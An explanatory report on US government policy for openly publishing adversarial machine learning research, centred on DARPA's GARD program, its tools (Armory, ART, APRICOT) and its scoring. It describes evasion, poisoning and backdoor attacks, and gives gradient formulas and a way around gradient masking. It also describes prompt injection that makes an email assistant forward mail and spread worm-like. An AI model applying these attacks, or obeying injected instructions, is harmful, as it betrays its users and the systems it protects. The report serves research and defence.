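# Why the US government openly publishes adversarial machine learning tools and attack taxonomies

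## Attacks on machine learning and the rules on publishing federal research

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how machine learning systems learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. These systems get their behavior from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. An attacker who can alter the examples, or craft an input unlike any of them, can often make the system fail without breaking into the computer that runs it.

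Several US government bodies and their partners publish information about such attacks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon, paid for open software that runs attacks against defenses, through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) program. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, issues a taxonomy of attacks. Its AI testing center has also devised new attacks on AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, released collections of sabotaged models under its TrojAI program. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks.

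All of these bodies serve national security or work with agencies that do, and rivals can read whatever they publish. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) says that some foreign governments exploit open research to avoid the cost of doing their own. American forces also use machine learning, so a technique that fools a foreign system may fool an American one. DARPA keeps the work of a newer program, SABER, secret. These risks raise the question of why the agencies publish attack knowledge at all, and how they choose what to withhold.

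### Four kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker makes a trained model give a wrong answer by changing its input, without altering the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy, describes an experiment in which researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on signs that a driver would still recognize.

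A poisoning attack usually comes earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the training data, or the model itself, so that the trained model misbehaves. For example, an attacker can target a spam filter that learns from past mail by sending spam that contains long runs of words common in legitimate messages. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail, until it is no longer worth using.

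A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behavior that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data. In a 2017 attack called BadNets, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels on those images to a class they had chosen. The model learned to associate the patch with that class. Other researchers later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. A door camera with such a backdoor could recognize staff correctly but admit a stranger wearing the trigger sunglasses. An ordinary accuracy test would miss the backdoor because the test photographs don't contain the trigger.

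Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Suppose someone uses an AI assistant to summarize email. An attacker sends a message telling the assistant to forward certain mail to an outside address, and when the assistant reads the inbox, it may do so. The weakness is in the design of these models, which, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, take in data and instructions through the same channel. The planted text could also tell the assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contacts, spreading the attack like a worm.

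### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker must know. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Many real cases fall between the two, as when an attacker knows a model's design but not its learned parameters.

White-box access makes evasion a problem in calculus. Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The attacker holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method, an early technique, does this in one step:

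x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction to change each pixel's value to increase the loss, and ε sets the size of the change. If ε is small, the image looks the same to a person, but the model may label it differently. Later methods take many small steps and, after each one, bring the image back within the permitted distance of the original.

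A black-box attacker cannot compute that gradient but can estimate it by making small changes to an input and observing how the model's scores change. Recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also avoid querying the target by training a substitute model, building a white-box attack against it, and trying the result on the real target, where it often works as well. DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, labels these "blind" attacks and points out that they negate any defense that only hides the model. Keeping a model secret therefore makes it harder to attack but does not make it safe.

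Knowing the defense matters as much to an attacker as knowing the model. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defense they must defeat, have a long record of success. In one study, researchers used them to get past 13 published defenses. People who work purely on defense still build strong attacks, because surviving weak ones is little evidence that a defense works.

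### How much work a publication saves an attacker

"Publishing an attack" can mean anything from printing its name to releasing a ready-to-use attack. The table lists the forms of publication in rough order of how much work they save an attacker, from least to most. This order is an analytical aid, not an official scale.

| What an agency publishes | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|
| A name and a definition | Find or invent a method, then everything below |
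| A research paper | Rebuild the method from its description |
| A dataset, such as poisoned images or backdoored models | Write the attack code, with examples to study and test against |
| Working code | Adapt the code to a target and tune it |
| A testbed: software that runs chosen attacks against chosen defenses under fixed conditions and scores the result | Carry the best-scoring attack over to a real target |
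| A tested plan against a particular fielded system | Get within reach and carry out the plan |

The order is not strict, because code for an attack that every current defense stops may be less useful than a paper on a new attack. Some attackers need neither code nor papers, so withholding a paper on optimization would not stop them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. Attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images instead of computing gradients.

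The last step in the table is the largest. A paper, dataset or testbed can describe a technique that works on models in general, and defenders can use the same material to test their own systems. A plan to attack one fielded system depends on facts about its sensors, software and weak points. An enemy can use those facts immediately, but almost nobody outside the system's operators and suppliers can use them to fix anything.

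### The rule on fundamental research

The main rule on publishing federally funded science is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan's administration issued in 1985. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study on whether the government needed controls on scientific information. The panel, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

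The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must use classification, and it must consider whether to classify the research before making the award. An agency may not restrict the reporting of unclassified research unless a statute provides for it.

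The definition depends on whether researchers in the field ordinarily publish such work and how far it has moved toward a product, not on how dangerous it is. A general method for fooling image classifiers easily meets the definition because researchers publish such methods all the time. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,354 references on adversarial machine learning on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. A method for blinding the camera on one model of drone looks much more like design work and would probably fall outside the definition.

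The exception for statutes worried some readers from the start. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. Later Pentagon policy mostly leaned toward openness. A 2008 memorandum, as the Federation of American Scientists reported, committed the department not to restrict the results of contracted fundamental research unless they were classified or a "statute, regulation, or Executive Order" required it. The directive mentions only statutes, not regulations or executive orders. The federation also reported that in 2010 Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told program managers not to structure unclassified fundamental research in ways that would bring it under export controls.

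### Classification, CUI and review before publication

Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. They classify it as confidential, secret or top secret according to how grave the damage would be. The subjects the order lists include the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems that relate to national security, which covers the bottom row of the table almost exactly. The order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security.

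Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information whose distribution the government restricts. Before 2010, each agency had its own labels for such material. In Executive Order 13556 (Federal Register, 2010), President Obama called the result an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" and replaced it with a single set of categories. Some of them could apply to attacks on AI, notably those for technical information with military uses and for weaknesses in information systems. According to a National Academies study, the Defense Department's contracts do not treat a project that includes CUI as fundamental research. A Pentagon program manager can therefore remove a project from NSDD-189's protection by adding CUI to it, without classifying anything.

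The agency decides whether a project is fundamental research when it makes the award. DARPA's standing terms for grants and cooperative agreements quote NSDD-189 and give the government sole discretion over that decision. If a good proposal falls outside the definition, the agency either works with the proposer to revise it so that it qualifies or makes the award with restrictions. One project can include both fundamental and restricted work, for instance when a company builds a restricted system and a university subcontractor does open research for it.

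The usual restriction is review before publication. A standard Pentagon contract clause on disclosure of information has long required contractors to get written approval before releasing even unclassified information about their work. It has exempted work that the contracting officer determines in writing to be fundamental research. Agencies also review their own staff's writing; NIST's Editorial Review Board, for example, approved the 2025 taxonomy before it was published.

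### Export controls

Export-control law could in principle stop an American from sending attack software to a foreign rival, but the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations do not cover published unclassified technology and software, with narrow exceptions such as some encryption software. "Published" means made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. The regulations also exclude technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish, provided they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The State Department's rules on arms exports similarly exclude information in the public domain.

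Agencies therefore have to make most of the decision when they release a tool. Once an agency has lawfully put an attack tool on a public website, these rules give it no way to keep the tool from a particular country. But a researcher who agrees to restrictions may lose the exclusion, and would then have to determine whether sharing the work with a foreign colleague counts as an export.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

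The rules on publishing results appear to remain in place, while the rules on people and partners have become much stricter. The White House's 2026 strategy describes American research as open and promises to roll back classification that needlessly keeps researchers out, but it also calls for automated security vetting of research proposals. The export-control changes it describes concern drones and missile technology, not published research.

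The rules on CUI are changing. In January 2025 the council that writes federal contracting rules proposed a government-wide CUI clause in the Federal Register (2025). The proposed definitions explicitly excluded fundamental research, according to EDUCAUSE, an association for information technology in higher education. The council published a revised proposal on June 23, 2026. It would give civilian agencies' contractors duties that have traditionally fallen on defense contractors, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). In September the National Archives office that oversees the program revised its guidance to agencies. The notice, ISOO (2026), cites cyber threats and foreign intelligence collection, and keeps the 2010 order as the program's basis.

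The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, has done the most to restrict research collaboration. In January 2026 it barred fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, as reported in Defence Connect's *US Department of War moves to protect research, prevent foreign influence*. A new matrix for judging proposals followed in March, and Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* warns faculty that certain international collaborations and co-authorships now affect their eligibility for funding. The department then ordered universities to audit their foreign collaborations, end the problematic ones and report by August 31. *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that the order went to 30 universities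 and that some have cut ties to comply. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the National Science Foundation has dropped some of its most controversial proposals on grants but still faces calls to revise its research security policies.

These measures are in tension with the Pentagon's 2008 policy, which opposed managing fundamental research to restrict foreign researchers' involvement. They still allow a lot of publication. An American team without foreign partners can post an attack online, where a laboratory in Beijing can download it the same day.

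### Stated and inferred reasons

These rules allow an agency to publish most general research on attacks, but they don't require it to fund a polished testbed or keep a public catalogue of attacks up to date. Agencies chose to do those things, and officials explained some of these choices in program announcements and in the publications themselves. The motives for the others can only be inferred from a contract term or a pattern in what an agency released and withheld.

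In the GARD announcement, DARPA said it would study blind attacks because they defeat defenses that depend on hiding the model. It did not give a reason in that passage for publishing anything. DARPA may have published GARD's tools because it thought secrecy a poor defense, but that is a plausible inference and deserves less weight than a stated reason.

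## How DARPA's GARD program was set up to be published

DARPA decided that GARD would be an open program before it chose the researchers. Its call for proposals, issued on February 12, 2019, set the terms for publication and specified which attacks researchers could use and which systems they could study. DARPA accepted proposals until April 11 and told bidders to assume a December 1 start. The winners joined on those terms. They included Intel, which led one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology.

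The program's first manager, Hava Siegelmann, presented GARD as a defensive effort. In DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), published six days before the call, Siegelmann said the field had "rushed ahead" while paying little attention to machine learning's weaknesses. She said GARD would try to prevent the "chaos" that could follow once attack methods matured.

In January, Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) had quoted DARPA as saying that the field increasingly suspected defenses would be harder to develop than new attacks. The call discusses one promising defense, adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs so that small changes no longer fool it. The method was slow and protected only against the kind of change its designers had chosen to measure, so an attacker could still fool the model by altering the input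 in another way.

DARPA therefore wanted defenses that worked against whole classes of attack, and testing them required a broad collection of attacks. Some teams would develop theory and defenses. Another would build the testbed and maintain "a library of implemented attacks from the literature", so working attack code was a required product of GARD from the beginning. No organization could win both kinds of award, so no team would grade its own defense. A separate government evaluator would design the test scenarios.

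### Only published attacks

DARPA said GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks" to develop and test defenses, and that developing new attacks was out of scope. The government would pick a set of published attacks at the start and revise it before the evaluations. The testbed team would add new attacks that researchers published during the program's four years. If a project ran short of suitable published attacks, the government would negotiate changes to the project's statement of work, which left DARPA some room to relax the rule.

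DARPA did not explain the ban. Researchers elsewhere were already producing attacks quickly, so DARPA may simply have wanted to spend its money on defense. The ban also spared it the difficult decision of whether to let a contractor publish a powerful new attack, since someone else had already decided to publish each method in the library. It is unknown whether DARPA had this advantage in mind.

In practice the line between published and new attacks was less clear. DARPA told the testbed team to adapt attacks to the test scenarios, for example to work in the physical world or under black-box conditions. This can take a lot of engineering, because an attack on a digital image sets the exact value of each pixel, whereas a printed sticker has to keep working as the lighting and the camera's distance and angle change. DARPA noted that the literature contained no physical attacks on audio systems,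 so a team that adapted a digital one to work over a loudspeaker would have created a new attack. DARPA also planned to explore simultaneous attacks in later phases, including attacks on systems with several kinds of sensor, and acknowledged that nobody had yet introduced simultaneous attacks.

Adaptive attacks raise a similar problem, because an attack designed to defeat a new defense cannot be in the literature before the defense exists. DARPA did not specify in the call whether tailoring a published method to a new defense counted as developing a novel attack. The most sensible reading is that DARPA banned new methods but allowed researchers to adapt published ones.

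### No military systems or data

DARPA also excluded attacks on military or other government systems, and any extension of the work to military datasets. The test scenarios would vary general conditions, such as how much the attacker knows, how much computing time each side has, and whether the attacker alters a digital file or a physical object. None would emulate a specific Defense Department system. Researchers would work with ordinary images, audio and video, including image collections on the scale of ImageNet, a large public set of labeled photographs. Military-specific sensors were not the focus.

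DARPA said this was because GARD was basic research on the limits of machine learning methods in general. The exclusions also kept GARD clear of the one specific danger that DARPA named as grounds for restricting publication, a "high likelihood of disclosing performance characteristics of military systems" or of manufacturing technologies unique and critical to defense. If DARPA found that a project posed this danger, the team would need its permission before publishing any information or results.

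This trigger depends on what a result reveals about a military system, not on how much harm an attack could do. A sticker pattern that hid cars from most public object detectors might be useful to an enemy, but it would reveal nothing about how any American weapon performs. A paper reporting the distance at which a particular drone's camera begins to mistake tanks for trucks would reveal how a military system performs. GARD's teams had no military data and no replica of a fielded system, so they had almost no information of that sort to disclose. DARPA also refused classified proposals and classified appendices, so bidders could not use them to bring secret information about such systems into the program.

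### Terms on release and foreign participation

DARPA expected bidders to be able to meet GARD's goals through fundamental research, which NSDD-189 leaves unrestricted as far as possible. The agency wrote that it did "not anticipate applying publication restrictions of any kind" to such awards, though it could still select a proposal that fell outside the definition of fundamental research and restrict its publication. Fundamental research projects were also exempt from the Pentagon's security requirements for controlled unclassified information (CUI), unless the work stopped being fundamental research partway through.

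NSDD-189 did not oblige DARPA to ask for public software, but the call includes several terms that favored release:

- The theory teams had to produce publishable papers in every phase. In the second phase, at least two papers were to offer general results to the research community.
- The testbed had to be "in a form usable by other organizations", and DARPA expected its developers to release it as open source.
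- Every team had to deliver source code and representative input data.
- Contractors would own the software they wrote, so DARPA encouraged them to choose intellectual property terms compatible with open source. Reviewers would consider whether a bidder's restrictions might hinder the government's efforts to put the technology to use.

The open-source terms appear in the intellectual property provisions, with no discussion of security. They seem intended to get a tool into wide use.

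Foreign organizations and individuals could take part if they complied with any necessary nondisclosure agreements, security regulations and export control laws, and some did. In *Episode 6* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast, apparently recorded in 2023, Siegelmann's successor, Bruce Draper, said that IBM's contributors included a team in Ireland and that GARD was "not a uniquely American project". He argued that if American software was safe but Canadian software had holes, combining the two would leave everyone exposed.

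### The reasons Bruce Draper gave

Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, took over the program shortly before the work began, after the previous manager left DARPA unexpectedly, so he inherited the terms of the call. His public explanations, which date from late 2021 onward, are good evidence of why DARPA promoted openness while he ran it, but weaker evidence of why DARPA chose openness in 2019.

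The main reason he gave was that researchers were bad at testing defenses. When it released GARD's tools on December 21, 2021, DARPA (2021) described existing evaluation methods as few and lacking in rigor. Researchers often believed a defense would work against a range of attacks, then found it failed against minor variations. Draper said the goal was to "raise the bar on existing evaluation efforts". This is directly a reason to release attack code, because researchers can't measure a defense without attacking it.

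Draper also argued that trust in a system often comes from knowing that a skilled evaluator has tested it with the right tools and data. He said on the podcast that Armory, GARD's testbed, was for groups that evaluate AI systems before an organization uses them, including systems bought from another company. He hoped policymakers could also use such measurements to set sensible rules, and thought insurers had a stake in them too. A testbed that only the Pentagon could run would not have helped most of these people.

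A third reason was that most of the systems that needed defending were not military. Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, in January 2022, that DARPA wanted to "get the knowledge out so developers can build systems that are defended". Those developers worked in the armed forces, elsewhere in government and in private companies. The military also buys commercial AI, and Draper asked how a buyer could know whether it was safe.

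On the podcast, Draper described a city where a large share of the cars drive themselves. An adversary who could make them crash could tie up the city without attacking any military target. Draper thought Silicon Valley had done little work on defenses against such attacks because most of its AI products, such as movie recommendations, were not critical to safety. On this view, DARPA was funding work that companies had neglected, and that work could protect private cars only if carmakers had access to it.

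Matt Turek, then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, made the same case at an event held by CSIS, a Washington think tank, and transcribed as *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). He described the country's technology base and critical infrastructure as "attack surfaces for an adversary" and said the most efficient way to get technology into the Pentagon is sometimes through a commercial product.

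Draper also compared GARD with cryptography, a field that he said had "embraced transparency" and found that technology improves when people are free to attack it. But he acknowledged on the podcast that researchers on adversarial machine learning have no measure equivalent to key length, which cryptographers can relate to the security a key provides.

He also gave two arguments there that are not in the 2021 announcement. First, DARPA wanted defenses in wide use before large-scale attacks began, and each new defense could reach developers quickly if they all used the same toolkit. Second, when asked about growing friction between countries, Draper said that open societies do well when individuals have power, while some other societies prefer a closed, centralized model. He said DARPA had chosen open source "to support a model that does well in the free world".

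Some of these reasons have more support in the earlier record than others. In its 2019 call, DARPA was already criticizing weak evaluations that relied on simplistic measures. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) also quotes Pentagon budget documents that attribute brittle defenses partly to "weak methods for testing and evaluation". Concern for civilian systems also goes back to the beginning, since DARPA's February 2019 announcement used a deceived self-driving car as its example and quoted Siegelmann on machine learning in critical infrastructure. The comparison with cryptography appears in neither of DARPA's 2019 documents. It may have influenced the original decision, but Draper may also have adopted it later to explain an existing policy.

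### The "related program" for the military

The January 2022 article also mentions that "a related program will address the military more specifically", without naming it. The best candidate is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), run by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). *CDAO JATIC*, by the software company Kitware, describes it as an effort to develop software for testing AI models across the Defense Department. CDAO was already presenting plans for JATIC seven months after the article, in *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022).

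About two years into GARD, Draper told Federal News Network that DARPA was working within the military community to make sure the armed forces properly tested AI systems before putting them into service, whether they had trained the systems themselves or acquired them elsewhere. That description fits JATIC, which also built directly on GARD's software. According to Two Six Labs, which developed Armory, the JATIC version began as an exact copy of the GARD one. SABER, DARPA's later program on battlefield AI, fits less well. The call for that program, *SABER*, concerns teams that attack AI-enabled battlefield systems to assess them, and it came about three years after the article. No available source connects Draper's remark to either program, so linking it to JATIC is an inference.

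The military program was not especially secret either, if *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a presenter's page about IBM's work with JATIC, is correct. IBM worked with JATIC to extend its own attack library for military uses such as drones and surveillance, and the page lists that extension as open source too. Two Six Labs did keep its JATIC work on a closed server in 2023, apparently because CDAO had not decided how to handle open source, but it planned for the JATIC version to replace the public one by the end of that year. Two Six Labs does not mention any finding that the code was dangerous.

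### What a collection of public attacks gives an attacker

The rule on published attacks does not fully address the worry about helping adversaries. A maintained library removes much of the work of rebuilding a method from a paper, which may omit important details. An attacker with a copy of a target model, or a good substitute, can run many attacks through the same software and keep whichever works best, which is nearly how a defender uses the testbed.

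GARD also planned to extend existing research as well as collect it. Draper told Federal News Network that earlier academic projects had mostly assumed an attacker who could alter the exact inputs to a system. To cover practical threats, Draper said, GARD had extended this work to stickers on stop signs and to poisoning, and had made sure it was "all out in the public". Researchers had published examples of both kinds of attack before GARD began, so this did not break the program's rule, but it moved public knowledge closer to the conditions a real attacker would face.

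Several features of the program limited how much it helped attackers. The ban on new methods matters most against the strongest rivals, since a state laboratory capable of attacking military AI can presumably turn a published paper into code by itself. IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox also existed before DARPA began supporting it, so attackers would have had a toolkit without GARD, though probably a less mature one. DARPA released defenses and training materials along with the attacks.

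Draper recalled on the podcast that as early as 2017, malware developers had worked out how to fool a company's AI-based malware detector and then attacked its customers. This shows that criminals could mount such attacks before GARD existed, though one case does not show that public tools make no difference.

Excluding military systems strongly protects against GARD revealing how a particular weapon performs, but protects less against general methods that carry over from one model to another, as blind attacks do. A military system that resembles a public model, or that a contractor built from one, could therefore be vulnerable to an attack developed entirely on public data. At the 2024 event, Turek gave the example of a sticker that could make an algorithm mistake a tank for a school bus.

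Less skilled attackers probably gain the most from ready-made code, and the call does not address them. Many of their likely targets are the commercial and civilian systems that Draper wanted to protect. The program's design therefore deals with the objection well for weapons secrets, fairly well for capable states, and poorly for people who could not have written the code themselves. To justify the risk from this last group, DARPA would have to show that defenders gained more from the code than these attackers did.

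No known public record shows officials weighing the possibility that rivals would use GARD's tools against American systems. A podcast host asked Draper whether GARD was looking at the dangerous uses of its own technology. Draper distinguished the misuse of AI systems that work properly from attacks that stop them from working. He said that GARD dealt with the attacks, and did not discuss what an adversary might do with its tools. FedScoop's *DARPA releases toolbox to test AI against attacks* reported that the tools would help keep foreign powers out of databases and code that might be used in weapons. That was the reporter's description, and it did not address whether foreign powers might use the tools themselves.

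Officials may have discussed the question privately, though the rules on fundamental research did not require them to.

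## What GARD released and what came of it

DARPA presented four GARD tools in December 2021. Armory is a testbed, and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) supplies its attacks and defenses. APRICOT is a set of photographs of printed attacks in real places. The fourth tool, from Google Research, is a collection of deliberately weak defenses that researchers can practice breaking.

All four were already available. IBM had started ART in 2018, as VentureBeat reports. MITRE released APRICOT in 2019, and Google released its exercises in 2020. Two Six Labs' *Armory open-source strategy*, which the company wrote for the Pentagon, dates Armory's first code to 2019 and describes it as open source from the start. The 2021 announcement therefore gave attackers little they could not already download, although DARPA had funded Armory and improvements to ART.

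### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

To run a test in Armory, a user writes a configuration file that names a dataset, a model, an attack and a defense. Armory then starts a container, a software environment packaged with a fixed set of libraries, so the test should run the same way on any machine. It loads the model with the defense attached, generates attacked inputs, records the model's answers and saves the scores. The example in Armory's documentation takes five commands to install the software and test a classifier on a standard set of small photographs.

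The developers wrote every attack and defense to a common format defined by ART. A researcher who has tested a defense against a one-step attack can therefore test it against a stronger one by changing only the attack named in the file. Armory also includes ready-made scenarios for several kinds of data, and each scenario specifies what the attacker knows and is allowed to change.

ART covers more types of attack than GARD did. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists evasion and poisoning, as well as extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it, and inference, in which an attacker learns private facts about the training data. DARPA limited GARD to attacks that make a model behave incorrectly, which excluded extraction and inference.

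Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine, speaking of the toolbox, that GARD "made it better." DARPA said the program was adding datasets and evaluation methods to it. The notes for a 2023 release, *ART 1.16.0*, mostly list defenses. Several are versions of randomized smoothing, which combines a model's answers over many noisy copies of an input so that developers can prove small changes won't alter the result. The release also improved the inference attacks.

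### The APRICOT photographs

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) tested whether printed attacks work outside the laboratory. The team, all at MITRE, designed 60 colorful patterns, called patches. Each was meant to make one of three public object detectors report one of ten objects, such as a person, a bottle or a suitcase, where there was none. An attacker could put a similar patch on a road to make a self-driving car stop or swerve for a vehicle that isn't there.

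A patch has to work at many distances and angles, so the team used a published technique called expectation over transformation. It searches for the patch p that gives the lowest average loss over many simulated scenes:

p̂ = argminₚ E[ L( f( t(x, p) ), y′ ) ]

Here x is a random photograph, and t pastes the patch into it at a random position, size and angle. The detector is f, and y′ is the object the attacker wants it to report. The attacker lowers the loss for a false answer, whereas the fast gradient sign method described earlier raises the loss for the true one.

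In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers took 1,011 pictures of the printed patches with their phones, indoors and outdoors. The patch usually fills about 2% of the image. For comparison, the team pasted the patches digitally into ordinary photographs. The table shows how often each detector reported a false object where the team had placed a patch designed for that detector.

| Detector | Intended object, pasted patch | Intended object, printed patch | Any false object, pasted patch | Any false object, printed patch |
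|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printing and photographing the patches cut their success by more than half in every case. The patches' small size in the photos probably explains part of the drop. Faster R-CNN reported the intended object in all 11 photos where a patch designed for it filled at least a tenth of the picture. Patches designed for one detector made another report the intended object in 5% of photos or fewer, except that SSD patches fooled Faster R-CNN in 14%.

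Braunegg and colleagues concluded that fooling detectors in the real world is hard, especially without access to the model. They also found that an attacker can develop a patch on a computer with some confidence that it will work when printed. The second finding is useful to attackers, but the photographs are less so, because the patches in them target three public detectors and mostly failed to make detectors report the intended object.

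The team also trained a separate model to find patches, using only computer-made images. It found about 98% of the patches in the APRICOT test photos, counting reasonably close matches. But a version trained on patches of random noise did almost as well, so the model was probably picking out bright, busy shapes. Braunegg and colleagues warned that an attacker could design patches that look more like natural scenes.

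### Google's practice defenses

DARPA called the defenses in Google's self-study repository "test dummies". Each one represents a common idea for protecting a model, and Google's researchers already knew how to break it. By trying to break it, the learner finds out why it seemed to work.

Defenses often look stronger in testing than they are because they hide the gradient without removing the weakness. Suppose a defense rounds each pixel value before the model classifies the image. A tiny change to the input then usually does not change the output, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based attack no direction for changing the image. A slightly larger change could still fool the model. An attacker can get around this by running the real defense to measure the loss, then ignoring the rounding step when computing the gradient.

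DARPA said the course was meant to improve researchers' evaluation skills and help them avoid common mistakes. Attackers need the same skills. A student who completes the exercises has learned to build adaptive attacks, and the same methods apply regardless of who owns the model.

### How DARPA scored a defense

DARPA's 2019 call set two main scores, which compare a model's accuracy in four conditions. N is its accuracy with no attack and P its accuracy under attack with no defense. B is its accuracy under attack with an existing baseline defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defense. The scores are the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

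DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

DFOM is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers, so a perfect defense scores 1. DIBD compares that recovery with the baseline's, and any score above 1 means the new defense is better.

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time normally and 10% of the time under attack. The baseline defense raises accuracy under attack to 25%, and the new defense raises it to 50%. The new defense recovers 40 of the 80 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.5. The baseline recovers 15 points, so the DIBD is 40/15, or about 2.7.

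For images, DARPA wanted scores above 0.3 and 1.3 in the first phase, above 0.7 and 2 in the second, and above 0.95 and 3 in the third. The defense in the example passes the first phase. It meets the second phase's DIBD target but misses the DFOM target. To pass the third phase, it would have to keep the model more than 86% accurate under attack, within four points of its normal accuracy.

A DIBD target is easier to reach when the baseline is poor. The third-phase DIBD target for sound and video was 100. A defense can hardly recover more than all of the lost accuracy, so it could meet that target only if the baseline recovered 1% or less of it. DARPA apparently expected existing defenses for sound and video to be nearly useless.

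Both scores also depend on the attack. If an adaptive attack cut the new defense's accuracy in the example from 50% to 20% and left the other figures unchanged, DFOM would fall to about 0.13 and DIBD to about 0.7, making the defense worse than the baseline. DARPA warned that researchers could game a simpler measure, N − M, by pairing a weak defense with a weak attack. A library of strong attacks makes it harder to overrate a defense by testing it against a weak attack, which supports Draper's case for releasing one.

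Besides accuracy, DARPA planned to measure the computing power and energy each defense used and the attacker's level of access, because a defense could meet its target and still be too expensive to use.

### What the program achieved

DARPA does not appear to have published GARD's final scores, so it is unknown whether any defense reached the third-phase targets. The call required the testbed team to deliver its test results, which suggests that DARPA has the scores. DARPA's program page, *GARD*, lists the four public tools but no results. Nothing indicates that DARPA withheld the scores for security reasons.

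Turek said in March 2024 that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, according to DefenseScoop. State-of-the-art defenses can still fall far short of 0.95. The program was winding down by then. The Pentagon had requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing in 2025.

Later work by members of GARD's research community suggests that the main problem remained unsolved. Xu, Szyller and colleagues, mostly Intel researchers, wrote in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) that no computationally efficient defense had come into wide use. Defenses that worked typically required at least ten times as much computation to train or run a model. An efficient defense that met the third-phase image targets across many attacks would be hard to reconcile with that account, but the account is consistent with a defense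 that met them using far more computation or against only a few attacks.

Outsiders can check some of the work because Intel Labs and Georgia Tech published the code for their GARD defenses, along with trained model weights and tools for collecting data in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. Anyone can attack those defenses and calculate the scores, and that includes people who want to defeat a system that uses them.

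### The Pentagon's versions of the tools

Military testers learned about all four tools early, in May 2022, when the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, referred readers to them in *GARD* (2022). The larger transfer was to JATIC, the Pentagon's AI testing program.

According to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), the department wanted such a program because its testers lacked experience with AI, existing tools were difficult to use across different missions and computer systems, and few tools simulated realistic operating conditions. JATIC focused on testing models, beginning with image classification and object detection. The presentation lists 11 tools, five of them already open source, including ART and Armory. However, joining the program's own server required an email address from the military, the government or an affiliated research center.

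Two Six Labs proposed a similar split for Armory. The public copy of the code would be the authoritative one, and the Pentagon's private server would copy from it about once a minute. Bug reports from the public would reach the private server, but JATIC's own reports and planning notes would not flow back. Two Six Labs said this was to prevent internal notes from leaking by accident. Such notes could show which models military testers were examining and where those models failed, information that would be more useful to an enemy than the test software.

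The result was armory-library. The company, now called Two Six Technologies, describes it as the successor to the GARD version and credits both DARPA's contract and an Army contract for JATIC. Armory-library no longer uses containers and works as an ordinary Python library, so users can build it into their own software.

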